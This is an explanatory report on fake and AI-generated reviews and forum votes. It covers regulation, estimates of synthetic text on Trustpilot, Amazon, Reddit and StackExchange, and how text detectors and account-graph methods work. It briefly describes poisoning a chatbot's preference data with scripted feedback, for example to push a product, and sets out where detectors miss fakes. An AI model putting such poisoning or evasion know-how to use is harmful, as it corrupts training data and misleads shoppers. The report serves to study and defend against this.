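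After reviewing companies' policies in 2025, the CMA wrote to 54 firms about their duties, according to the international consumer-protection network ICPEN. It has since opened investigations into Autotrader, Feefo, Dignity, Just Eat and Pasta Evangelists, announced together in its *Fake and misleading reviews*. The investigations do not mean that the companies broke the law. Separately, Google promised the CMA that it would improve its processes against fake reviews and sanction the people who write them and the businesses that benefit.

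Regulators in other countries are also scrutinizing platforms. Italy took action against the review site Trustpilot in 2026. Canada's Competition Bureau is investigating how Amazon markets its reviews and ratings, and Osborne writes that the Bureau is examining whether Amazon has a "business interest" in leaving fake reviews up. The Bureau has made no finding against the company.

Osborne wants regulators to make platforms lower the search ranking of products whose sellers buy reviews. Evidence from Amazon supports this. Products in the economists' sample kept most of their improved search position for at least two months after sellers stopped recruiting reviewers, even as their ratings fell, so deleting reviews left sellers with much of the benefit. But for AI training, duties to prevent and remove fake reviews matter more, because they can improve the data before a developer collects it,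 while lowering a product's search ranking leaves its false rating in place.

### Feedback that only a developer sees

All these laws are meant to protect shoppers, and they are poorly suited to preference data. The FTC's rule defines a consumer review as an evaluation of a product, service or business that appears on a site for displaying such evaluations. A thumbs-up on a chatbot's reply goes to the developer and is not published, so it falls outside the definition even if a script generated it.

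An upvote on a forum is public, but it usually judges an answer rather than a product. Another provision of the rule comes closer to covering upvotes. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Early Reviews Are In* (2026) notes that the rule prohibits selling, buying or using fake indicators of social media influence, including likes and followers. That ban concerns people who misrepresent their own influence or importance for a commercial purpose. It might cover a consultant who buys upvotes to look like an expert, or a software company that buys GitHub stars to impress customers, but probably not someone who buys votes for strangers' answers to change what a model learns.

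The British and Singaporean laws have similar limits. The British Act covers reviews relevant to a consumer's decision about a purchase, and the Singapore Commission tied the offence in the Lambency case to a consumer transaction. A false vote on a programming answer doesn't directly affect a purchase decision or a transaction. Sites that rank chatbots by public vote are a harder case, because people may use the ranking to choose a product even though they never see the individual votes.

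False feedback could still harm shoppers indirectly. Suppose a manufacturer used thousands of accounts to give a chatbot positive feedback for recommending its blender, and the next version recommended it more often. The FTC could try to use its general power over unfair or deceptive practices, which does not require a published review. To prove unfairness, it would have to show that the practice caused or was likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid. When the FTC withdrew its Rytr order, it faulted its own earlier complaint for not connecting the generated text to any actual deception. By that standard, it would need evidence that the false feedback had entered training and changed the recommendations, and the developer would hold most of that evidence. The developer could act sooner by closing the accounts under its terms of service, if it noticed them.

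## How much of the public record is synthetic

Review platforms know more than anyone else about the fakes on their sites, and several publish yearly counts of what they remove. Some outside researchers run an AI-text detector over a sample of reviews or posts. Others look for changes in large groups of texts after language models appeared or improved, without judging any single text.

The figures range from about 1% to almost 40%, partly because sites differ and partly because each method measures something different. Platforms count reviews that broke their rules, whether a person or a program wrote them. Detectors flag reviews whose wording resembles a language model's, including honest reviews that guests polished with a chatbot. Neither count gives the true share of reviews in a collection that are synthetic.

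### What platforms remove

Trustpilot removed 7.8 million fake reviews in 2025, or 11% of all reviews submitted, according to Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026). SalesTechStar's *Trustpilot Trust Report*, which reprints a company announcement, puts the share at 6.1% for 2023 and 7.4% for 2024.

This does not mean the number of fakes nearly doubled. Trustpilot credited the 2024 increase to better technology, including new software that looks for signs that somebody bought a review. TechInformed, a trade publication, reported that automatic removals rose 53% that year. Better software, more fakes from sellers, or both could explain that rise.

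Business Quarter reports that automated detection accounted for 91% of the 7.8 million fake reviews Trustpilot removed, or about 7.1 million. NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026) less carefully reports that automated systems caught more than 90% of the fake feedback, which sounds as if fewer than one fake in ten got through. These figures exclude fakes that nobody noticed. If Trustpilot had missed ten fakes for every one it removed, the software's share of removals could still have been 91%.

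The number of fakes left on the site depends on the catch rate, the share of all fakes that the platform removes. NewsIreland.EU puts total submissions at 70 million, so about 62.2 million reviews remained. If Trustpilot removed no genuine reviews, the possibilities look like this:

| Catch rate | Fakes submitted | Fakes remaining | Fakes as a share of remaining reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 million | 0.9 million | 1.4% |
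| 75% | 10.4 million | 2.6 million | 4.2% |
| 50% | 15.6 million | 7.8 million | 12.5% |

Mistaken removals would change these results much less than the catch rate does. If a tenth of the removed reviews were genuine, the 1.4% in the top row would fall to about 1.3%.

To measure the catch rate, someone would have to post a known number of fake reviews and count how many stay up. The British consumer group Which? tried something similar when it signed up with brokers who sell Google reviews. The fake reviews appeared even though Google said its systems scan every review before publication, but the test didn't show how often fakes get through. A catch rate of 50% is plausible. In the study of Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers on Facebook, Amazon eventually deleted 43% of the reviews on the sellers' products, though some of the deleted reviews may have been honest.

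Google reports that it blocked or removed over 292 million reviews in 2025 and published more than 1 billion (Samantaray, 2026, *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps*). If the two groups do not overlap, Google rejected roughly 23% of submitted reviews, about twice Trustpilot's share. But Google counts all reviews that violated its policies, which can include abusive reviews by real customers as well as fakes.

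Amazon's *Ensuring Customers Have a Trustworthy Reviews Experience* reports "hundreds of millions" of suspected fake reviews blocked in 2025 but gives no total for comparison. A single script that repeatedly submits reviews can also inflate the count of blocked attempts, so that count is a poor guide to how many people are cheating or how many fakes shoppers see.

A developer who copies a site's public reviews gets only those that passed its filters, so Trustpilot's 11% overstates the problem for AI training if the filters work well and may understate it if they don't. The age of the reviews also matters, because a dataset drawn from Trustpilot's whole archive would include many written before ChatGPT existed. People had submitted 398 million reviews to the site by the end of 2025, about one in six of them during that year.

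The remaining fakes can also influence AI answers without entering any training set, because a chatbot that looks up reviews while answering can repeat a fake one. In March 2026 the marketing firm Seer Interactive examined 804,491 AI-generated answers about 1,926 brands in a study for Trustpilot. Business Quarter reports that the answers cited Trustpilot at least twice as often as any other review site.

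### What detectors flag

*Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated* (Spero, 2025) reports that Pangram's AI-text detector flagged 909 of 30,000 reviews of 500 best-selling Amazon products in ten categories. Pangram sells the detector, and the article recommends its browser extension to shoppers, so the company has a commercial interest in the subject. That doesn't make the 3% figure wrong, but the sample came from the first page of reviews for very popular products, so it may not represent Amazon as a whole. The article also gives no false-positive rate, the share of human-written reviews that the detector flags by mistake.

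When machine-written reviews are rare, that rate makes a great deal of difference. Flagged reviews consist of the machine-written ones that the detector catches and the human-written ones that it gets wrong:

flagged share = prevalence × true-positive rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

The true-positive rate, also called sensitivity, is the share of machine-written reviews that the detector flags. Solving for prevalence gives

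prevalence = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose a detector with 70% sensitivity flags 900 of 30,000 reviews, or 3%. The sensitivity figure is invented for illustration, not a measurement of Pangram's product.

| False-positive rate | Estimated prevalence | Human-written reviews among the 900 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.3% | 0 |
| 1% | 2.9% | about 290 |
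| 2.5% | 0.7% | about 740 |
| 3% | 0% | 900 |

The main uncertainty is about the detector. An increase of 1.5 percentage points in its false-positive rate cuts the estimate by three quarters. Checking more reviews wouldn't help much, because with a random sample of 30,000, chance alone would usually move the flagged share by no more than about 0.2 points in either direction.

Of the 909 reviews Pangram flagged, 93% carried Amazon's "Verified Purchase" label. Spero concludes that shoppers can no longer rely on the label. However, he does not give the verified share for unflagged reviews, which may be just as high. If many of the flagged reviews were false positives, a high verified share would be expected, since real customers wrote them. Even a correctly flagged review may come from a buyer who asked a chatbot to tidy up her notes, or from a paid reviewer whose refunded purchase still counts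 as verified.

The flagged reviews were also more favourable. About 74% gave five stars, compared with 59% of the rest, and 10% gave one star, compared with 22%. Sellers who generate praise would produce this pattern, but so would satisfied customers if they used chatbots more often than angry ones. Spero acknowledges that some of the reviewers may have meant well. But he is wrong to write that federal law forbids all AI-generated reviews, since the FTC's rule does not cover an accurate review that a chatbot polished.

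Other detector surveys have produced much higher numbers. In *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a detector and applied it to 2.4 million texts from Reddit, Quora and the blogging site Medium, dated January 2022 to October 2024 (July 2024 for Reddit comments). They also ran the detector on human-written text from each site to measure its false-positive rate. The last column below applies the correction to their final figures, assuming a sensitivity of 98%, which is close to the detector's accuracy on their test set.

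| Site | Flagged at the start | Flagged at the end | False-positive rate | Corrected prevalence at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | 1.31% | 2.45% | 1.70% | 0.8% |
| Quora answers | 2.06% | 38.95% | 1.36% | 38.9% |
| Medium posts | 1.77% | 37.03% | 1.82% | 36.6% |

The correction removes about two thirds of Reddit's figure but hardly changes Quora's. No plausible false-positive rate could account for Quora's flagged share of 39%. If the detector caught only 70% of machine-written text outside the laboratory, Quora's corrected figure would rise to about 55%, while Reddit's would be only 1.1%.

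Low estimates depend heavily on the false-positive rate, as Reddit's figures show. Reddit's starting figure of 1.31% was below the false-positive rate of 1.70%, so the formula gives an impossible negative prevalence. The false-positive rate evidently varied between batches of comments. If it was 1.31% instead, the final estimate for Reddit is 1.2% rather than 0.8%. Prevalence on Reddit probably did rise, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

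Even Quora's figure may include answers that reflect a real person's judgment, because Sun and colleagues trained their detector to treat a person's draft as AI-generated if a language model had polished it.

The finding matters for preference data because Wang and colleagues also trained models on Quora pairs. If their Quora answers were as recent as these, many of the pairs may have included a machine-written answer. The labels would still be usable as long as the votes were honest.

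Machine-written text may also be less popular. On Medium, posts that the detector classified as human got more likes and comments on average than posts it classified as AI-generated. If the same were true on a forum, machine-written answers would tend to be the rejected answers in preference pairs, and a reward model might learn to score them lower. But Medium authors with few followers also had the highest share of posts classified as AI-generated, and posts with a small audience would get fewer likes whoever wrote them.

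### Trustpilot before and after new models

A different approach doesn't require classifying individual texts. If people use language models to write fake reviews, a better or cheaper model might change the reviews that appear in the following days. In *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026) looked for such changes among 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024. They picked ten dates on which OpenAI cut prices, released a model or did both, and compared the seven days before each date with the seven days after. These two-week windows contained about 2.8 million reviews of 72,298 companies.

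Ratings can change for many reasons, such as a holiday or a postal strike, so the researchers needed a comparison group. They used Trustpilot's verified reviews, which are linked to a confirmed transaction or experience and should be harder to fake in bulk. About 60% of the reviews were verified. The researchers calculated how much unverified reviews changed after each date and subtracted the change in verified reviews of the same companies. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out anything that affects both groups equally.

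After the OpenAI dates, unverified reviews became slightly more negative relative to verified ones:

- The average rating fell by 0.017 stars.
- The share of one-star reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points.
- The share of five-star reviews fell by 0.46 percentage points.

Verified reviews barely changed, and the two groups had been moving in parallel during the week before each date. The effects are statistically significant but very small. Unverified reviews were already about one star lower on average, and the change widened that gap by less than 2%. An increase of 0.34 percentage points is roughly three or four extra one-star reviews per thousand unverified ones. This conversion is approximate because the researchers averaged over companies and days instead of weighting every review equally.

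Lerman and colleagues suggest that companies used the new models to attack competitors. Fake complaints about a rival are harder to trace than fake praise, because a company that receives praise is the obvious suspect. A convincing complaint may also need more detail than a convincing compliment, and so benefit more from a better model. Among companies with at least 50 reviews, the effect appeared mainly in those with the fewest and the most. A few bad reviews can seriously damage a small company, and a large one has many customers to lose.

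The changes followed model releases rather than price cuts, which makes sense because generating reviews was already cheap. At OpenAI's March 2023 prices, a hundred-word review cost about three hundredths of a cent. But the result rests on only four dates with a release and no price cut, all between May and December 2024. Ratings were also lower after one of the price cuts, on March 1, 2023. That date could reasonably count as a release too, because OpenAI first offered the model behind ChatGPT to outside developers that day.

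Some of the other results fit the explanation less well. The researchers expected machine-written reviews to resemble one another, but the unverified reviews did not become more alike or longer after the OpenAI dates. The number of reviews did not reliably increase either. The researchers did find signs that companies more often received 20 or more unverified reviews in a day, with a peak around the third day after an event. This result was only marginally significant in the main analysis, though it was stronger for model releases alone.

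Without a rise in the number of reviews, it is hard to tell whether someone added one-star reviews or Trustpilot removed more five-star ones. Lerman and colleagues could see only the reviews that remained after moderation. If Trustpilot tightened its filters when a new model came out, and fake praise was easier to spot than fake criticism, the remaining reviews would look more negative even if nobody had attacked a competitor. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule this out, but they consider it less likely because a general change in filtering should not produce short bursts or affect the smallest and largest companies most.

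They also describe their estimate as a lower bound on AI activity, since it captures only the response to each new model and not the reviews people were already generating with AI. That is correct if AI-written reviews caused the change, but if something else did, the estimate is not a lower bound. Either way, it cannot be converted into the share of Trustpilot reviews written by AI.

The shift towards one-star reviews can be consistent with Pangram's finding that AI-written reviews are unusually positive. Pangram looked at the wording of prominent Amazon reviews, including those that real customers had polished, while the Trustpilot study measured a change over a few days on a site that filters heavily. Contamination may therefore push the ratings used to train a recommender system down as well as up, and discarding only suspicious praise would leave fake negative reviews in the data.

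### Posts and comments on Reddit

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, set out to learn whether people had stopped asking strangers for advice. They found that the number of posts in Reddit's advice communities had not declined. But AI-written posts could have masked a drop in human ones, so they also checked how much machine-written text had accumulated.

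The researchers compared advice communities, such as those on law, taxes and computer repair, with 90 hobby communities on subjects such as knitting and houseplants. Their sample covered January 2021 to November 2022 and January 2024 to November 2025. They scored each text with Fast-DetectGPT, a detector that gives higher scores to text that more closely resembles a language model's output. They then averaged the scores for each group and compared how the averages changed. They did not use the scores to label individual posts.

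To convert a change in the average score into a share of posts, the researchers had four language models write posts for real Reddit titles and scored the results. GPT-4o's posts scored 2.48 units above human ones on average, so if GPT-4o wrote 10% of a group's posts, the group's average would rise by about 0.25. The difference between advice and hobby communities was 0.053 units, which corresponds to 2.1% of posts. If the posts came instead from GLM-5.2, a 2026 model whose posts are harder to detect, the same difference would correspond to 3.4%.

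This means the share of AI-written posts rose by about 2 to 3 percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby communities, not that 2% to 3% of advice posts are AI-written. The result would be the same if the share had risen from zero to 3% in advice communities and stayed at zero in hobby communities, or if it had reached 13% in advice communities and 10% in hobby communities. The average score fell in both groups, by 0.102 units in advice communities and 0.155 in hobby communities, and the advice communities look more machine-written only because their scores fell less.

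Comparing the groups removes any error that stays constant, such as a detector's tendency to misjudge people who write in a second language, but it doesn't remove the effect of changes in who is writing. Ibrahim and Zaki repeated their analysis of post counts for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and found that some types of community were already diverging by as much as the effects other researchers had attributed to ChatGPT. Writing styles could diverge in the same way. The margin of error is also wide, from 0.2 to 4.1 points with GPT-4o as the reference and from 0.3 to 6.5 with GLM-5.2.

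For preference data, comments matter more than posts because datasets such as SHP consist of pairs of comments. An AI-written question changes what people are asked to judge, but a reward model learns its preferences from the answers. Ibrahim and Zaki scored 223,775 comments and found no extra rise in AI-written comments in advice communities. Using Fast-DetectGPT, they estimated a relative fall of 5.7 points. Using Binoculars, a detector that works better on short texts, they estimated a change of less than one point from zero, with a margin of error of a few points.

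This is good news for anyone collecting Reddit comments, but the detectors had trouble with comments from some models. Given one human comment and one from GLM-5.2, Fast-DetectGPT would score the GLM-5.2 comment higher only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Binoculars would do so about 70% of the time. Neither detector recognised comments from GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek-V3 well enough for the researchers to estimate from its scores what share of comments were AI-written. If people had mostly used such models, the number of AI-written comments could have grown undetected. More than half of the comments in advice communities also couldn't be scored because they were shorter than 200 characters.

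In six communities where people ask questions out of curiosity, including askscience and explainlikeimfive, the share of AI-written comments appeared to rise more than in hobby communities, by about 2 points according to Binoculars and 6 according to Fast-DetectGPT. Six communities are too few to support a firm conclusion, but they matter because SHP draws on both askscience and explainlikeimfive. SHP is old enough to avoid most of the problem, but a new dataset built the same way would not.

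### Answers on StackExchange

Wang and colleagues built WorldPM's preference pairs from StackExchange, a network whose sites adopted rules against AI-written answers early. Stack Overflow, its programming site, banned ChatGPT-generated answers on December 5, 2022, five days after the chatbot's release. Moderators said such answers read well, were often wrong and arrived faster than volunteers could check them. Many of the network's other sites announced similar rules in the following weeks.

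People kept posting machine-written answers anyway, judging by the answers' wording. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) tracks 56 words across 3.8 million answers posted on 170 of the network's sites from January 2019 to March 2024. Language models use these words far more often than people do. The author took them from earlier studies and fixed the list before reading any of the answers, which ruled out choosing words because they happened to have become more common there.

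The increase differed widely between sites. It tended to be smaller where people more often edited their own answers within 30 days of posting, a habit that predates ChatGPT. People on those sites may have used ChatGPT less, though the author could not test this. The pattern also appeared among answers that nobody had edited, so people removing the telltale words cannot fully explain it.

An average for the whole network would therefore be a poor guide for a developer who uses only some of its sites. Wang and colleagues got about as good results from the mathematics board alone as from the whole network, so a developer could use only the sites where vocabulary had changed least. But word counts are a crude measure. People may pick up a chatbot's favourite words from reading its output, and anyone evading a ban can ask the chatbot to avoid them. The answers also stop more than a year before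 Wang and colleagues published WorldPM.

A fall in human activity could make the labels easier to corrupt even if the number of fakes stayed the same. Ibrahim and Zaki cite an estimate that activity on Stack Overflow fell 25% relative to other websites after ChatGPT's release, although their own results suggest treating such comparisons with caution. When fewer people vote, more answers will differ by only one or two votes, so a few false votes could decide more pairs under WorldPM's rule.

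None of these studies counts false votes, which leave no text to examine. Finding them requires voting records that usually only the platform has.

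## How platforms detect synthetic reviews and what they miss

A platform can judge a review by its wording or by the behaviour of the account that posted it. The wording may show that a language model probably wrote the text, while account behaviour may show that one seller probably arranged fifty reviews, whoever wrote them. A developer who downloads the published reviews gets all the wording but little of the evidence about behaviour.

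### What text detectors compute

Some AI-text detectors, including Pangram's, are classifiers trained on examples of both kinds of text to tell human writing from machine writing. Their developers don't specify what to look for, so the classifier learns whatever differences help, such as punctuation or a preference for certain adjectives.

Statistical detectors need no labelled examples. They use an ordinary language model to measure how predictable a text is. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) is based on the idea that language models choose likely words more consistently than people do. Suppose a review begins "The kettle boils very", and the scoring model gives the next word a 50% chance of being "quickly", 30% of being "fast" and 20% of being "slowly". The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61, and their probability-weighted average is −1.03.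 The log probability of "quickly" is 0.34 above that average, while that of "slowly" is 0.58 below it.

Fast-DetectGPT adds up these differences over the whole text and divides the total by the standard deviation that random draws from the model's predictions would produce:

score = (actual log-probability − expected log-probability) / standard deviation

Human texts typically scored close to 0 and machine-written ones about 3. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, the method caught 80% of ChatGPT's. A higher threshold wrongly flags fewer human texts but misses more machine-written ones, according to BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a research brief from the University of Chicago.

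Binoculars, the other detector that Ibrahim and Zaki used on Reddit comments, scores text using two language models. It measures how surprising the text is to one model, then divides by how surprising the other model's predictions are to the first. A review of an unusual product contains surprising words whether a person or a model writes it, and the division partly corrects for this.

### High scores on familiar text

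A trained classifier's accuracy depends heavily on the test. For *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach (2026) summarised real Google reviews from before 2018 and had six language models write new reviews from the summaries. They used 50 prompts and 117 tones, and made some of the reviews harder to detect by paraphrasing them or asking for spelling mistakes. Then they trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to distinguish the 78,724 machine-written reviews from human ones.

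On reviews held back from training, the detector had an F1 score of 99.98%. F1 combines the share of a detector's labels that are right with the share of relevant texts it finds, and 100% means no mistakes. On RAID, a public benchmark of machine-written text on many subjects, the same detector scored only 41% for film reviews, 36% for news and 30% for Reddit posts. Another of the team's detectors, trained on news, scored about 34% on Google reviews even though it labelled every one as machine-written.

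When Schäfer and colleagues gave their own prompts to three language models that were new to the detector, it still scored above 99%, even on reviews of 20 to 100 words, so unfamiliar models were not the main problem. On RAID, it caught every film review by ChatGPT and GPT-4 but hardly any by GPT-2, a much older model. The researchers suspect that the detector had partly learned traces of their prompts. Sellers write their own prompts, so the 99.98% score is a poor guide to how many fakes the detector would catch on Google Maps. Broader training helped, and a version trained on the Google reviews and all three kinds of RAID text scored at least 95% on each, but the researchers had to know in advance what kinds of text it would be used on.

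Two other laboratory results have the same weakness, because the researchers generated the fakes themselves. Loke and GC, in *Detecting AI-Generated Reviews for Corporate Reputation Management*, reported 98.5% accuracy on Amazon reviews written by ChatGPT. Toronto Metropolitan University announced that its researchers' two best models caught more than 97% of computer-generated reviews.

The accuracy of statistical detectors depends on which model does the scoring. *A General Method for Detecting Information Generated by Large Language Models* (Mao, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites a test of DetectGPT, the predecessor of Fast-DetectGPT, with the model GPT-J as the scorer. Given one human text and one machine-written text, DetectGPT ranked them correctly about 92% of the time when GPT-J had written the machine text, but only 60% of the time when GPT-2 had.

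Commercial detectors have worked better than open-source ones on text from newer models. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) tested five detectors on reviews of scientific papers. The open-source ones failed on text that newer models wrote from varied prompts, while Pangram caught more than 90% of the machine-written reviews and flagged no human ones. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and its competitor GPTZero correctly classified all 200 human texts and all 200 machine-written ones, including Reddit posts. However, a detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of human texts would still have about a 5% chance of classifying 200 of them correctly. Where machine-written reviews are rare, even that error rate could mean that many of the flagged reviews were written by people.

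### Short, polished and second-language reviews

Most reviews are too short to give a detector much evidence. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,000 Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products, which averaged 30 words. Only a tenth exceeded 60. Pangram has advertised that its detector works on texts "as short as 75 words", a minimum that would exclude more than nine in ten of those reviews. Loke and GC left the shortest quarter of Amazon reviews out of their dataset, using a cutoff of 33 words.

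Fast-DetectGPT has more difficulty with short texts because of how it calculates its score. If a writer favours likely words to the same degree throughout, the numerator grows in proportion to the length of the text, but the standard deviation in the denominator grows only with its square root. A machine-written text that scores 3 at 150 words would therefore score only about 1.3 at 30 words, much closer to the scores of ordinary human writing. A very short review, such as "Works great, fast delivery", may be word for word the same whether a customer or a machine wrote it.

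AI-polished reviews are hard to classify because neither "human" nor "AI" is fully right. For *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026), researchers had a language model polish 2,100 human reviews of scientific papers while keeping every point. The detector MELD flagged 39.5% of the polished reviews but almost none of the unpolished human ones. In the *Policies* study, Pangram classified 74.7% of polished reviews as human, while GPTZero classified only 10.5% as human. A platform that switched between Pangram and GPTZero could therefore treat most of its polished reviews differently. Discarding polished reviews would remove real judgments from preference data.

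A detector can also analyze the claims in a review. *Sem-Detect* (2026) uses the tendency of language models to make more similar points than people do when reviewing the same scientific paper. It wrongly flagged fewer than 3.5% of polished human reviews as machine-written. The same method might work for product reviews, since a language model hasn't used the product and can only rephrase its description. It would work less well on reviews with only one claim, or on those from a service like Reputifly, which based its fakes on what real customers had written.

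Ibrahim and Zaki cite evidence that detectors are also biased against non-native writers of English. One possible reason is that the statistical scores count predictable wording as a sign of machine writing, and someone with a smaller vocabulary will more often choose the common word that a language model would predict. Such writers also have more reason to ask a chatbot for help with their English. A developer who deleted every flagged review would therefore remove a larger share of their opinions than of other people's, and the trained model would reflect native speakers' preferences more heavily.

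### Human readers and chatbots as judges

Meng and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise machine-written reviews. They told ChatGPT o1 to write 25 product reviews of varying length, with slang and occasional typing errors. They mixed these with 25 real reviews and asked 288 British adults to label each one as real or fake. The participants were right 50.8% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. They labelled 36% of the machine-written reviews and 34% of the real ones as fake. Their average confidence was 67 out of 100.

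Participants were more suspicious of favourable reviews, whether or not a machine had written them. Human readers are therefore less likely to suspect a fake complaint about a competitor than fake praise. Familiarity with language models did not help participants detect machine-written reviews. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion about experienced users, but it tested them on articles, which give readers much more to go on than short reviews do.

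Language models from early 2025 did no better than people at spotting fake reviews. Meng and colleagues gave the same 50 reviews to seven leading models, which together caught about 9% of the fakes, and one model, Grok-3, classified every review as real.

Newer language models are much better than older ones at detecting machine-written text. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,000 human texts and 15,000 machine-written ones. Models from 2023 and early 2024 missed more than 80% of the machine-written texts. The eight models from 2026 missed an average of 13.4% of the texts written by models of their own generation and wrongly flagged 3.6% of the human ones. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had an average F1 score of 99.2%.

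Some language models can therefore now recognise machine-written text. But these texts were mostly 150 to 300 words long, and the prompts asked for plain continuous prose rather than imitations of careless customers. The average error rate would also be too high for many review sites. If 3% of reviews were machine-written, a detector with the 2026 models' average accuracy would flag more human reviews than machine-written ones.

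### Following the accounts

Platforms can see when each review arrived, which device and network address it came from, and what else the account has posted. They can look for a shop that rarely gets reviews but receives twenty in a day, or for fifty accounts that use the same phone. Most such signs can have an innocent explanation. A television programme may have featured the shop, and hundreds of hotel guests may share one network address. Platforms therefore combine several signs before acting.

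*Combat AI With AI* (Gambetti and Han, 2023) summarises earlier research on Yelp, which found that measures of reviewing activity, such as the number of previous reviews, were the most useful for distinguishing fake reviews from real ones. Accounts that repeatedly posted fakes also had fewer friends and photos.

Some signs appear only when a platform compares accounts with one another. TechInformed reports that Trustpilot's software for finding purchased reviews uses graph-based models, which represent reviewers and businesses as points and reviews as lines between them. The undercover work by Which? provides an example of what such a graph can reveal. Walsh, in *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews*, describes how the group invented a business called Gold Lion Labs and bought five-star reviews for it from a broker, apparently in 2022. Eleven appeared on Facebook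 in one day. Which? then looked through the reviewers' public profiles and linked 19 of them to 168 other businesses. A platform could do the same automatically:

1. **Draw the graph.** Each of the 19 profiles has a line to Gold Lion Labs and lines to the other businesses it has reviewed.
2. **Count what each pair of reviewers has in common.** Nineteen profiles make 171 pairs. All of the reviewers had also given five stars to the same Mexican restaurant in Oregon, so every pair shares at least two businesses.
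3. **Compare the overlap with chance.** Suppose the site lists a million businesses and each profile has reviewed 50. Two people choosing at random would share an average of 50 × 50 / 1,000,000 = 0.0025 businesses. Neighbours naturally share more, so a fair comparison would use people from the same area. One of these reviewers, however, had praised a mechanic in west London, a wheel repair service in Texas and a removal company in Canada.
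4. **Keep the unusually strong links.** Ordinary customers drop out because they share few businesses with one another, which leaves a tightly connected group.
5. **Check the group against other records.** Reviews that arrived together, or accounts that share a device, strengthen the case.
6. **Search outwards.** The platform looks for more accounts that share several businesses with the group. One shared business is not enough, because the restaurant in Oregon presumably has real diners. Which? extended its own search through the reviewers' friends and found hundreds more businesses.

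None of these steps requires reading the reviews, so the method works equally well on human-written text, machine-written text and ratings with no text. It can also avoid flagging a hotel guest who polished her review with a chatbot, since she has no unusual connection to other reviewers.

Finding a group doesn't guarantee that the platform will remove it. When Which? gave Facebook a list of 29 fake profiles, Facebook removed 18 at first and the rest more than a month after Which? first reported its findings. On Trustpilot, a fake company called Gold Lion Labs collected 19 five-star reviews in three weeks and scored 4.6, against an average of 3.6 for its type of business. Two accounts had posted the same French sentence saying that the company and its reviews were fake. Trustpilot has since introduced its software for finding purchased reviews, so the test does not measure how well Trustpilot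 performs today.

Graph methods have trouble with accounts that post only once, because those accounts have no other reviewed businesses in common. At one company that already had a Trustpilot warning for misleading behaviour, Walsh found that 91% of the five-star ratings came from accounts with no other reviews. Trustpilot can't just reject newcomers, since 22 million people wrote their first review there in 2024. A supplier of fake reviews can exploit this by using each account once, but then needs a new account for every review. The shoppers Amazon sellers recruited on Facebook are even harder to catch, because they used their own established accounts and had made many other ordinary purchases.

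### Verified purchases and bare votes

Meng and colleagues conclude that review sites should rely on trustworthy purchase verification, because neither people nor software could recognise the fakes from the text. Under that system, anyone posting a hundred fake reviews must arrange a hundred purchases, which leave payment and delivery records that the platform can add to its graph.

Verifying purchases only partly solves the problem, because sellers can refund reviewers for what they bought, as sellers on Amazon did. A site that accepted only verified reviews would also lose honest ones, such as those from people who received the product as a gift.

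Forum upvotes have neither text nor a receipt, so platforms can judge them only by how accounts behave. The graph method still applies, with answers in place of businesses. If the same twenty accounts repeatedly vote for the same obscure answers within minutes of one another, the pattern is suspicious even though no individual vote is. But one bought vote from a long-established account looks just like an honest vote from somebody with unusual taste.

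### What remains after filtering

The fake reviews that remain on a site are the ones its filters missed, so they are harder for a developer's detector to catch than the full set originally submitted.

Suppose a platform receives 100,000 reviews, 10,000 of them machine-written, and its text detector catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the human ones. The platform removes 8,000 machine-written reviews and 900 human ones, leaving 91,100 reviews, about 2.2% of them machine-written. If a developer downloads these and runs the same detector with the same threshold, it will flag nothing, because the platform has already removed everything it would flag. The developer may conclude that the data are clean, although 2,000 machine-written reviews remain. A detector with the same accuracy but independent errors would catch 1,600 of them, though it would also wrongly flag another 891 human reviews.

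Real detectors fall somewhere between these extremes. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had classified as human and 500 that it had classified as AI-generated. GPTZero flagged only 10 of the articles that Pangram had passed. Using Pangram as the second check would have added many more flags, since it had flagged 108 of the 598 articles that GPTZero passed. Without knowing who wrote the articles, though, there is no way to tell whether those 108 flags were correct.

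A developer can also lower the threshold, which catches more machine-written text but discards more human reviews. Another option is to apply a newer detector to old data. Gambetti and Han tried something similar with Yelp. They had GPT-3 write 12,000 fake restaurant reviews, trained a detector on them, and applied it to reviews that Yelp's own filter had let through. The reviews it flagged gave higher ratings on average, came from less established accounts, and were more often about restaurants with fewer visitors. That pattern suggests that the detector found some fake reviews, but nobody confirmed who wrote the ones it flagged.

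The example of the 100,000 reviews assumes that the platform checks only text, but platforms also use their account and device records, so they may remove many fakes whose wording looks human. The developer benefits from these removals but can't repeat the checks or find out how well they worked. According to ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?*, outsiders who look for fakes can fall short because they lack access to the platforms' data.

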